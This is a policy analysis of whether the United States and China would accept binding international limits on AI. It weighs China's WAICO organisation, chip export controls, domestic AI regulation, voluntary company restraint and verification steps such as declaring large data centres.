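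Beijing was blunter about what others should stop doing. In four sentences of the Initiative, it opposes disinformation and political interference, the theft of personal data, exclusive groups, and the disruption of supply chains through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China that same week.

If every country followed these proposals, the United States would have to give up its chip controls, while China could keep doing most of what it already does. By Yoder's reasoning, proposals that favour the country making them are weak evidence of its good intentions.

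One proposal in China's Action Plan, for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment", could lead to real checks. Countries could use the platforms to accept each other's test results. But the plan lists them among ways to help developing countries, and they would also make it easier for Chinese companies to sell models abroad based on tests done in China.

China also changed its position on the kind of institution it wanted. In 2023 it supported talks within the UN on an institution "to govern AI". Two years later it proposed an organisation for cooperation, WAICO, with headquarters in Shanghai. Ma listed its goals as innovation first, then development, then governance. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* describes WAICO as running alongside the UN's work on AI and not within it. A UN institution might also have been weak, but China would have had less say over its design.

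### The founding agreement

Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Some sources give a figure of 28, probably because they leave out China; Asia Times, for example, reported that China had formed partnerships with 28 nations. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 29 founders, including China, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, South Africa and Serbia. Eight more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37. No major Western democracy has signed.

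Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article.

| Subject | What the agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian AI only |
| Organs | A Council of member states, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat |
| Voting | Consensus or, if that fails, two thirds of the members present and voting |
| Quorum | Two thirds of all members |
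| Money | Annual contributions from members, gifts that the Council approves, and income from projects |
| Start | After three states have ratified it |
| Leaving | At least one year's written notice |
| Inspectors or judges | None |

The main duty Magliveras describes for WAICO members is paying contributions. The Council will set these on the model of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, whose members belong to different contribution classes. The Council may also consider each country's level of development. Governments, companies and individuals may also give money, provided their gifts do not distort WAICO's purposes.

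The voting rule is slightly surprising, because China called for decisions by consensus in 2023 and benefits from consensus at the UN. In WAICO it can be outvoted. With 29 members, 20 make a quorum, and if all 20 vote, 14 can carry a decision. Magliveras puts the number at 13, but that is just short of two thirds of 20. In the organisation's first days, if only three states had ratified the agreement, two could meet and decide for all three.

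Accepting this rule is a small concession for China. The Council's listed functions are to match suppliers with customers, build skills, coordinate strategies and standards, encourage open-source work and support the UN's efforts, and a country that lost a vote on any of these would lose little. The concession would be larger if the Council could restrict what members do with AI. Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, and the Council can set up subsidiary bodies, which might in theory include inspectors. But many members will depend on China for technology and training, so they are unlikely to use their votes against it, and if they did, China could leave after a year.

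### What WAICO costs China

The founding agreement is enough to answer the first of the four questions. China created an organisation with no evident power over Chinese AI. The cost to China is harder to establish, because most of it is still to come.

A headquarters is a sunk cost once built, while salaries and annual contributions are instalment costs. According to Caixin Global (2026), China has also promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, centres for applying AI in partnership with regional blocs, and an AI system called Mazu that would warn 30 countries of dangerous weather. The training offer averages 1,000 places a year, or about 28 for each of the other 36 members if they received them all.

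Some of this spending may not be new. Veronika Blablová, one of three experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), sees WAICO so far as mostly bringing together work China was already doing with individual countries. If so, founding it added less to China's costs than the list of promises suggests.

Beijing has also staked some prestige on WAICO. Xi Jinping gave the main speech at the conference that followed the signing, and China would be embarrassed if the organisation declined. That gives Beijing a reason to keep WAICO running and well funded, but not to slow down a Chinese laboratory.

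An unwilling state would have paid these costs too, because it would expect something in return. Suppose that founding and running the organisation costs 8 and brings 10 in influence and business. Any government, willing or unwilling, comes out 2 ahead even if it gains no trust. A payment works as a signal only when the sender would regret making it if observers weren't convinced, and China has no obvious reason to regret this one.

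The organisation is too new for its conduct so far to show much. An early test may come if Beijing limits the export of Chinese models, as it is reportedly considering. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should still be able to download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. If Beijing did restrict them, members that had joined for access to Chinese AI would have a reason to complain. Whether they complained, and whether Beijing gave way, would show how much their displeasure matters to it. But they could hardly accuse China of breaking the agreement, because a promise to encourage open-source work does not oblige anyone to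 release a particular model.

### Evidence of concern about risk

Some Chinese scholars who work closely with American counterparts argue that the concern is real. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University, Xiao Qian writes that experts from both countries have similar fears about where AI is heading. Xiao singles out cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and warns that a government might mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack. The proposed remedies include better communication about major incidents and joint discussion of how to test models.

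Xi's speech in Shanghai also fits this reading. According to Chatham House, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring and emergency response systems, and for AI to remain under human control. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that rapid progress in the most advanced models has made China more attentive to their risks. In August 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (Sheehan 2024) found that safety had already become a higher priority for Beijing but remained entangled with geopolitical competition.

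It is less clear that this concern explains WAICO. Addressing the risks of AI together is one of its four formal purposes, but the three work priorities SESEC lists are training and access for developing countries, matching supply with demand, and supporting the UN. A government that founded an organisation mainly to prevent disasters would probably have put safety on that list, and would have tried hard to include the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Any state may apply to join, but Beijing seems to have designed WAICO to attract poorer countries.

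When Beijing refers to "human control" of AI, it may mean control by Communist Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet. Chatham House points out that the phrase effectively means this in China. A party that wants to keep AI under its own authority has a sincere reason to fear a system that nobody can control, but it would also be reluctant to let foreigners supervise Chinese models.

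Xiao cites China's policy documents as proof that it is open to dialogue. They are fair evidence of that, but much weaker evidence that it would accept limits. Sun Chenghao, another contributor to the Tsinghua collection, wants the two countries to cooperate but expects mutual transparency about nuclear weapons and other strategic systems to be difficult in the near term, with verification among the obstacles. Sun therefore recommends starting with less sensitive subjects. The advice is sensible, but it implies that even a Chinese advocate of cooperation does not expect Beijing to open its most important systems soon.

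### Evidence of competition for influence

Ma was open about wanting China to lead. China hoped to use its "first mover advantage", especially Shanghai's, to build international consensus. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South.

The organisation's design suits that aim, because China would be the supplier in most matches between supply and demand. Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a powerful model that anyone could download and adapt. Chatham House argues that China's attempt to lead on governance would make little progress without models like this. Alicia García Herrero, an economist writing for CEIAS, thinks Beijing wants such open models to become the world's default, although fierce competition leaves the companies that make them with little profit.

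WAICO members may adopt Chinese rules along with Chinese technology. Blablová expects standards to spread more through the models and infrastructure that countries adopt than through official documents. Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 worries that WAICO will make state control of information look normal. The Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, warns of a "tech trap", a term that echoes the accusation that Chinese infrastructure loans trap poorer countries in debt.

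In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, Basu (2026) expected Beijing to build agreement inside WAICO and then use it to coordinate positions at the UN. China had some experience with this approach, since its 2024 UN resolution grew out of a "group of friends" of about 80 countries and UN bodies, which it chairs with Zambia. Basu compares the whole effort to how the United States shaped the early internet to reflect its own values and benefit its own companies.

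Chinese officials describe the same activities as a service to countries that others have neglected. Ma called WAICO "an important international public good". A Chinese research institute quoted in PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* presents the organisation as the alternative to an American approach of export controls and exclusive blocs. The claim of service is also partly true, because a country that receives training and a storm warning system benefits whatever China's motive.

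How much influence China has gained is uncertain. In May 2026 Basu wrote that developing countries had not backed the institutions Beijing was proposing, but two months later 28 countries signed up to one of them, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Joining required little of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that they share China's views. Kazakhstan, for example, joined WAICO in July, a month after joining an American-led technology partnership.

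### Evidence of an effort to loosen technology controls

China has objected to American controls in nearly every forum where it discusses AI. In Shanghai, Xi criticised the "overstretching" of national security (Fortune 2026) and said no single country should dominate AI. One of WAICO's purposes is to create an open and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, lists access to technology and easier export controls among the things China "truly cares about". According to ChinaFile, some critics of engagement expect Beijing to use safety talks as cover for raising these complaints.

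However, WAICO is poorly suited to removing the controls. Washington and the other governments that matter most for advanced chips can ignore its decisions. The Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, has joined the American partnership instead. At best, WAICO could help China portray the controls as unfair to poorer countries and perhaps gradually make them diplomatically harder to maintain.

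WAICO could also help China cope with the American controls. If many countries build their services on Chinese models, Chinese companies will have customers and partners that the controls do not easily reach. WAICO would then be more useful for coping with the controls than for getting them lifted.

The wish for influence explains more of WAICO's design than the other two motives do. It accounts for the choice of members, the emphasis on training and trade, the location and the lack of inspectors. Concern about risk better explains the Action Plan's point on safety and parts of Xi's speech, and resentment of the controls explains the sharpest sentences of 2023. A government could have all three motives and still refuse every binding limit, so identifying China's motive would not settle whether it is a willing state.

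### American offers to other countries

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, three days before China's. Basu notes that the part on diplomacy is about "counter[ing] Chinese influence in international governance bodies", alongside a wider effort to spread American standards through American infrastructure. The plan also proposes to export complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries. Exporters expect to be paid, so the offer is not a sacrifice, and an American government opposed to any limit on AI would have made it just as readily.

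Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Its founding declaration is non-binding. Ten new partners joined at a summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and the United States and 34 other countries signed a separate statement in favour of AI-led growth. Tanner and colleagues report that Washington then offered funding of between $1 million and $50 million for three projects, starting with a system to speed up shipments through Panama's ports. That money would be a real cost, but it would buy the United States more secure supply chains.

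On 2 September 2026, innovation ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that the United States chairs this year, issued a joint statement on new technologies. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) presents it as the start of an American answer to WAICO. The ministers agreed on pro-innovation policies, worker training, intellectual property, technical standards and investment in supply chains, none of which limits AI. China's representatives joined the consensus, so the statement is hardly a rival to what China offers, and China's agreement is no better evidence of its intentions than Washington's.

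American and Chinese offers to third countries therefore give an observer equally little reason to think that either government would accept limits. But China's proposals include passages on testing and human control, whereas the American ones are about growth, exports and competition with China. Beijing gives up nothing by writing about testing, so this difference mainly shows that it sees more value than Washington in appearing cautious.

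### A clause that would change the assessment

China's role in WAICO would become strong evidence of willingness if China accepted a clause on testing before release. The clause would require members to let independent evaluators test their most capable models, including those a company meant to keep for its own use. If a model failed, the member would have to hold it back until the Council cleared it, and would have no vote on that decision.

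Almost the whole burden would fall on China, because no other member has comparable models. Testing open models would be a small concession, since anyone can examine them once they are public. China would give up more by showing outsiders Chinese companies' unreleased models and by giving other governments the power to delay a product, and an unwilling government would want to avoid both.

The evaluators would have to be people whom Beijing neither chose nor paid, and they would have to publish their results. Otherwise, a Council of countries that rely on Chinese aid might approve every Chinese model, and China could accept the clause without giving anything up. The clause would also not cover military AI unless members first widened the agreement's scope.

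Even if China were open to the clause, it might refuse because the United States is not a member and would accept no limit in return. China could offer to accept the clause as soon as Washington accepted an equivalent one. But if Washington was certain to refuse, the offer would be cheap talk, like the American offer of inspections "anytime, anywhere" during the Cold War. A better offer would be to admit the evaluators immediately and make only the power to delay releases conditional on the United States doing the same.

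Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of willing states and 3% of unwilling ones would accept the full clause without waiting for their rival. Of the 1,000 states in the earlier example, 90 willing and 21 unwilling ones would accept. Acceptance would raise the chance that a state is willing from 30% to about 81%, while refusal would lower it only to about 24%.

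## Chip controls and rules at home

A government negotiating with a rival chooses its words partly to influence that rival. It writes export controls and rules for its own companies mainly for other reasons, and these measures usually cost somebody money. They could therefore reveal more about its intentions than its speeches do, as the order to American hospitals may have revealed American intentions to Khrushchev in 1962. But each measure has several plausible motives, few of which have anything to do with limiting AI.

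### American controls and relaxations

Companies train advanced AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration also introduced licensing requirements for chip exports worldwide, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Trump administration soon said it would not enforce the worldwide requirements.

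Washington both tightened and loosened its chip controls in 2025. In April it halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, and in July it let them resume. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, tightened the rules twice more that year, according to its *News and Updates* (2026). In August it stopped foreign chipmakers from sending American equipment to their Chinese factories without a licence. In September it extended the restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they at least half owned. In November Washington suspended the ownership rule for a year under a trade truce in which Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths.

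On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20. A rule issued in January (Federal Register, 2026) limited shipments to China and Macau to half the number that went to American customers. Buyers had to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory had to check every shipment. Washington also collected a 25% tariff when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, passed through the United States on their way to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

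The administration tightened the controls again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres in other countries, which the rules on physical shipments did not prevent. Data centres anywhere in the world now need an American licence to supply large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies based in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). The same rule requires licences for sales of advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies with sales already under way have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

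### Why China left most of the chips unbought

China did not take most of the chips the United States was willing to sell. By the end of May 2026, Washington had approved exports of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but congressional records mark them "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). CSIS attributed the lack of H200 deliveries that month to Chinese restrictions on purchases. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress that the number shipped was "trivial" (ChinaTechNews.com, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026).

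Beijing then allowed some chip imports case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had received some. Washington's licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China. Several large internet companies each obtained about 10,000. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them, but did not say why. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports.

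Chinese companies already need more computing power than they can get, so this policy shows that Beijing will accept slower progress now to reduce its dependence on American technology. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from the May summit in Beijing, where chips were not on the agenda partly because China had become less eager to get the controls lifted.

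The sacrifice makes more sense as protection for Chinese chipmakers, which gain customers when foreign chips stay out of the country, than as restraint. If Beijing had wanted less AI development, it would have had little reason to let companies use their American chips abroad.

China's pursuit of chip self-sufficiency also doesn't show that it would reject limits. A state planning to race would want chips that its rival couldn't cut off, but so would a state that expected to negotiate, because it wouldn't want an agreement that only the other side could enforce. Self-sufficiency does make an agreement harder to verify and enforce. As Chinese chips replace Nvidia's, American sales records will be less useful for estimating what China can train, and Washington will have less to withhold if China breaks its word.

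### Racing, bargaining or enforcing limits

The immediate effect of the November rule is to make it harder for Chinese companies to get computing power, whether Washington wants to win a race, gain something to trade in negotiations, or keep dangerous AI development within limits. A government's other actions would depend on which of these it wanted.

| Evidence to look for | Winning a race | Bargaining | Enforcing limits |
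|---|---|---|---|
| Whose AI development the government restricts | Only its rival's | Only its rival's | Its own as well |
| How the rival can obtain relief | It cannot, while the race lasts | By conceding something, perhaps on trade | By staying within the limit and allowing checks |
| What happens after an agreement on another subject | The controls stay | The controls loosen | The controls stay |

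The text of the rule is mostly evidence that the United States is racing China. Johnson quotes its aim, to "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. It sets no model size or safety standard that would entitle a Chinese company to relief. It exempts systems used by online retailers and social media companies, which the Commerce Department considers less of a threat to national security. American developers face no equivalent restriction, and in July the United States allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to import advanced chips without a licence. A government trying to limit the most dangerous training would also have worried about how much computing power those buyers were using.

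The case that the rule was a bargaining move rests partly on its timing. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) points out that Trump often announces threats or penalties on technology before meeting Xi. The Treasury, which leads the talks with China, also wrote the rule with the National Security Council. But the administration had another reason to act that week. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned after scrutiny of ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Press reports also accused the Commerce Department of ignoring smuggling.

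Suppose an observer initially thinks the three motives are equally likely. If a government that wanted to bargain had a 40% chance of issuing such a rule just before a summit, and a government with either of the other motives had a 10% chance, the timing would raise the probability of bargaining from 33% to 67%. If the scandal raised the chances of issuing the rule to 50% and 40%, the timing would raise the probability of bargaining only from 33% to 38%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a domestic crisis can make the timing of a rule nearly useless as evidence of its motive.

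Washington's earlier conduct is better evidence that it will bargain with its chip controls. It suspended the ownership rule in 2025 as part of a deal. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) also reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, at least some officials weighed the controls against the wider relationship.

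The H200 sales don't fit very well with a US determined to race China on AI. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler pressed staff to speed up the approvals. But the sales were not a gesture of restraint either. They brought Nvidia revenue and the government a quarter of the chips' value, and Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". A state unwilling to restrain itself could have approved them for those reasons alone, especially if it hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips.

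China's Foreign Ministry called the restrictions in the November rule "typical economic coercion" and contrary to the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. That same week Xi went to the airport to welcome Trump, which Ng says Xi had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Beijing had given up nothing to make the threat, and it did not let the dispute spoil the summit.

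The rule may still be useful for a future agreement. Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must now identify who is using their chips, and senators have proposed that the Commerce Department track chips after sale. Inspectors checking a limit on training would need similar information, and chips held abroad could serve as collateral for a promise. The United States would move from controlling a rival to enforcing a limit if it collected the same information about large American data centres and let China see enough of it to check compliance.

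A state can want to stay ahead and still accept a mutual limit, because its lead gives it something to offer. But a government that expects to keep its lead has less reason to make that offer. The American chip controls are therefore modest evidence against US willingness to accept a limit, and the relaxation of those controls is hardly evidence for it.

### What each country requires of its own developers

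A state that accepts an international limit will eventually have to impose it on its own companies. Domestic rules therefore show what a government is prepared to demand of them and whether it has the legal power to carry out a promise.

| Measure | What developers must do | Binding on developers | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | Nothing, though the order invites them to give the government early access to models | No | Cyberattacks |
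| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Yes | Catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes | Catastrophic risk |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Meet similar duties and, from 2028, undergo a yearly independent audit | Yes | Catastrophic risk |
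| Chinese model registration, since 2023 | Pass a security assessment and register before offering a model to the public | Yes | Political content, among other harms |
| Chinese labelling rules, since September 2025 | Mark AI-generated content | Yes | Deception and control of information |
| China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026 | Nothing specific to advanced models in its new article on AI | Only its general duties | Network security and AI development |
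| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, September 2025 | Nothing, though it recommends safeguards | No | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

### Washington's voluntary order

The June executive order offers developers a classified test of how well their models can carry out cyberattacks. The National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026).

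Administration officials disagreed even about this voluntary scheme. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. Earlier drafts reportedly gave the government 90 days of early access to a model, and A&O Shearman describes the cut to 30 days as a compromise between officials focused on national security and those opposed to regulation. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, promises in its opening section not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation".

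A government willing to accept limits might begin with a voluntary scheme while it learned how to test models, but an unwilling one would also want the scheme, because it gives American agencies early knowledge of new cyber weapons and of the flaws they could exploit. The order is also hard for Beijing to learn from. The threshold is classified, participation is optional, and the administration reportedly told the government's testing centre to stop publishing evaluations while it implemented the order, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

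Washington can be much firmer. Asia Society reports that the Commerce Department used export control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it feared adversaries would bypass the model's safeguards. The ban placed a real burden on an American company, but its purpose was to keep a capability away from foreigners, so it is little evidence of whether Washington would hold back a model that Americans wanted to use.

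### State laws and federal attempts to override them

The three state laws deal more directly with catastrophe. California's, for example, covers the risk that a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The laws rely on disclosure, reporting and audits, and do not require developers to get permission before releasing a model.

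Most of these duties cost developers little. Several leading companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required it, much as countries were removing currency restrictions before they accepted Article VIII. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law covers, though bad publicity or a lawsuit could cost far more. Illinois requires yearly audits, the first that any state has required, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits are a more substantial instalment cost, and they give someone outside the company a chance to discover that it has not followed its own framework.

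State legislatures passed these laws, so they are evidence of what American voters and politicians will support, not of the federal government's intentions. Much of the federal effort has gone into overriding them:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans were looking for another way to pass such a ban by November, according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.
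- The Trump administration created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* mentions among its earlier measures. The department then intervened in a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms, according to Pillsbury.
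- In June 2026 two members of the House, one from each party, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
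- In September Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would also override state laws but would let the federal government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

A government can want to override state laws without opposing limits on AI. Companies can reasonably prefer one national rule to fifty, and a state law cannot implement a treaty with China. A federal law that removed the state rules without comparable replacements would be evidence that Washington is unwilling to accept limits. The Senate draft would be evidence that it is willing, particularly if the president supported the power to block models despite the industry's objections. The draft would also give Washington a clear legal power to stop a dangerous model's release, without which it cannot credibly promise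 Beijing to hold one back.

### China's stricter rules and their other purposes

China already has some control over releases through its registration system, which applies to generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A company that fails the assessment cannot lawfully launch its service. The technical standard lists 31 risks to check for, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". Others include discrimination, commercial violations and breaches of privacy.

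This system takes up developers' time and makes their products less useful, but the Communist Party would want it even if AI posed no risk of catastrophe, so an unwilling government would have created it too. Registration also does not apply to models that a company develops and uses only internally, although such a model could escape the company's control or help build a more dangerous one.

Enforcement in 2026 followed similar priorities. *2026 AI Regulations in China* (China Briefing, 2026) attributes the stricter enforcement to labelling requirements and rules for particular sectors. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the internet regulator sanctioned the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI for labelling violations. Labels can protect people from fraud and fake videos, but they also help the authorities trace and manage what people see.

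Chinese policy documents address catastrophic risks. The new article in the Cybersecurity Law promises better monitoring and assessment of AI risks, as well as support for research and computing infrastructure. Framework 2.0 discusses humans losing control of AI, and Asia Society notes that China's framework lists misuse in the nuclear, biological and chemical fields. Version 3.0, published in September 2026, also covers AI agents and open-source models. These documents support the view that Chinese officials take the dangers seriously, but companies can ignore their recommendations without penalty.

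A requirement to test the most capable models for such dangers would be much stronger evidence, and China does not seem to have one. In July 2026 the authorities began building a national safety benchmark, but Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it targets problems such as data leaks and false answers. Asia Society found that Beijing still had no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

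Chinese AI companies have published few safety test results. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. Companies may have tested many others privately, and older or smaller models may have needed less testing. Still, the government has not made publication a priority, although it could presumably do so through the registration system.

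Chinese courts may put more pressure on developers. Under an opinion from the Supreme People's Court, a provider of generative AI software is liable for harm only if it was at fault (Yablonskaya, 2026, *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*). An official commentary adds that as AI systems become more autonomous, their developers and providers owe more care relative to users. A company that skipped reasonable tests could therefore face claims after an accident. But courts usually act after somebody has suffered harm, which is too late for the worst risks.

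Beijing has a working system for keeping models off the market but uses it mostly against content it dislikes. American states have written rules about catastrophic risks, but the federal government has neither adopted them nor given itself clear power to stop a release. Each country could move closer to a binding limit with a fairly small change. In China, that would mean adding tests for dangerous capabilities to registration and extending registration to models used internally.

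### When companies hold back

Some developers have gone further than their governments require. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of building its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, until January, while the company improved security and alignment (making models behave as intended). Smaller-scale research would continue.

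The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because Anthropic's researchers can keep finding improvements to use once training starts, and its competitors have not stopped.

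A six-week delay can be costly to Anthropic even if it barely slows the field, because a leading model may be overtaken within months. The delay is therefore some evidence that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, though it would be stronger evidence if outsiders could confirm when training would otherwise have begun. Anthropic may also benefit from looking careful, because it sells to businesses that worry about safety and has filed to go public.

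In China, Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement. The company published the model's weights in November and could no longer stop others from training the missing skills back in.

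The state newspaper Global Times has presented such caution as a sign of Chinese responsibility. Its article *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that DeepSeek has adopted stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. MiniMax restricted some capabilities of its M4 model, which had broken modern encryption schemes in tests, and said it would offer them separately to a few approved research institutions in China. This may be sensible security, but it would also suit a government that wanted to keep a useful capability for its own country. Foreign observers therefore cannot tell from the restriction alone whether the aim is safety or advantage.

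Restraint by a company is weak evidence about its government because the government neither chose it nor gave anything up for it. Anthropic could have delayed training under a president who favoured binding limits or one who opposed them. Suppose a leading company would pause in this way under 30% of governments willing to accept binding limits and 25% of unwilling ones. If we initially thought a government had a 30% chance of being willing, seeing the pause would raise that estimate to only 34%.

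Anthropic and the US government are openly at odds. Asia Society reports that in April the White House forced out the new head of the government's testing centre after four days over previous work for Anthropic. China's government has more influence over its companies, which makes it harder to know whether a company or the government decided on a precaution. A precaution that officials privately ordered would be better evidence of their intentions than one a company chose itself, but a rival would need to learn of the order.

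A company can also reverse its policy without breaking any of its government's promises, and a competitor can take the customers it loses. Beijing may still treat a company's pause as a sign of American policy, much as Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as a sign of American power.

A government's response to a company's restraint is more informative. It could require competitors to take the same precaution, or protect the company from losing public contracts because of it. The Trump administration did the reverse for military uses in June, when it ordered an end to Pentagon contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. Few companies will keep restraining themselves for long if their own government penalizes them for it.

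## Which acts would show willingness to accept binding limits

A company's restraint is little evidence of its government's willingness to accept binding limits, so an observer has to look at what governments do. Washington and Beijing could each take at least seven actions that would be evidence of that willingness or its absence. These actions differ in how much a willing and an unwilling state would each lose by taking them, what the rival could see, and how quickly the state could undo them.

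### Declaring large data centres

A government could give its rival a list of every data centre above a stated size, with its location, power supply, and the number and type of its AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats locating this hardware as an early goal, because monitoring AI development or use may depend on it.

A state that lists its data centres gives up secrecy it cannot recover. A willing state would lose little, because most AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window*, and buildings of that size are hard to hide from satellites. An unwilling state would have to either reveal the sites it meant to use for cheating or omit them and risk its rival later finding one and proving the list false.

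A rival could check a government's list of its AI chips against satellite images, electricity use and chip sales. But smuggled chips leave few formal records, and even an honest government may refuse to disclose chips in military data centres. If the list covered only civilian sites, governments could supply it with little trouble whether or not they were willing to accept binding limits.

A state that gives a rival a list of its sites cannot take it back, but the list goes out of date as new sites open. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. The exchange has continued through several military crises, but neither country has accepted limits on its weapons. Rivals can evidently declare sites for years without being willing to accept such limits.

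### Admitting inspectors to one site

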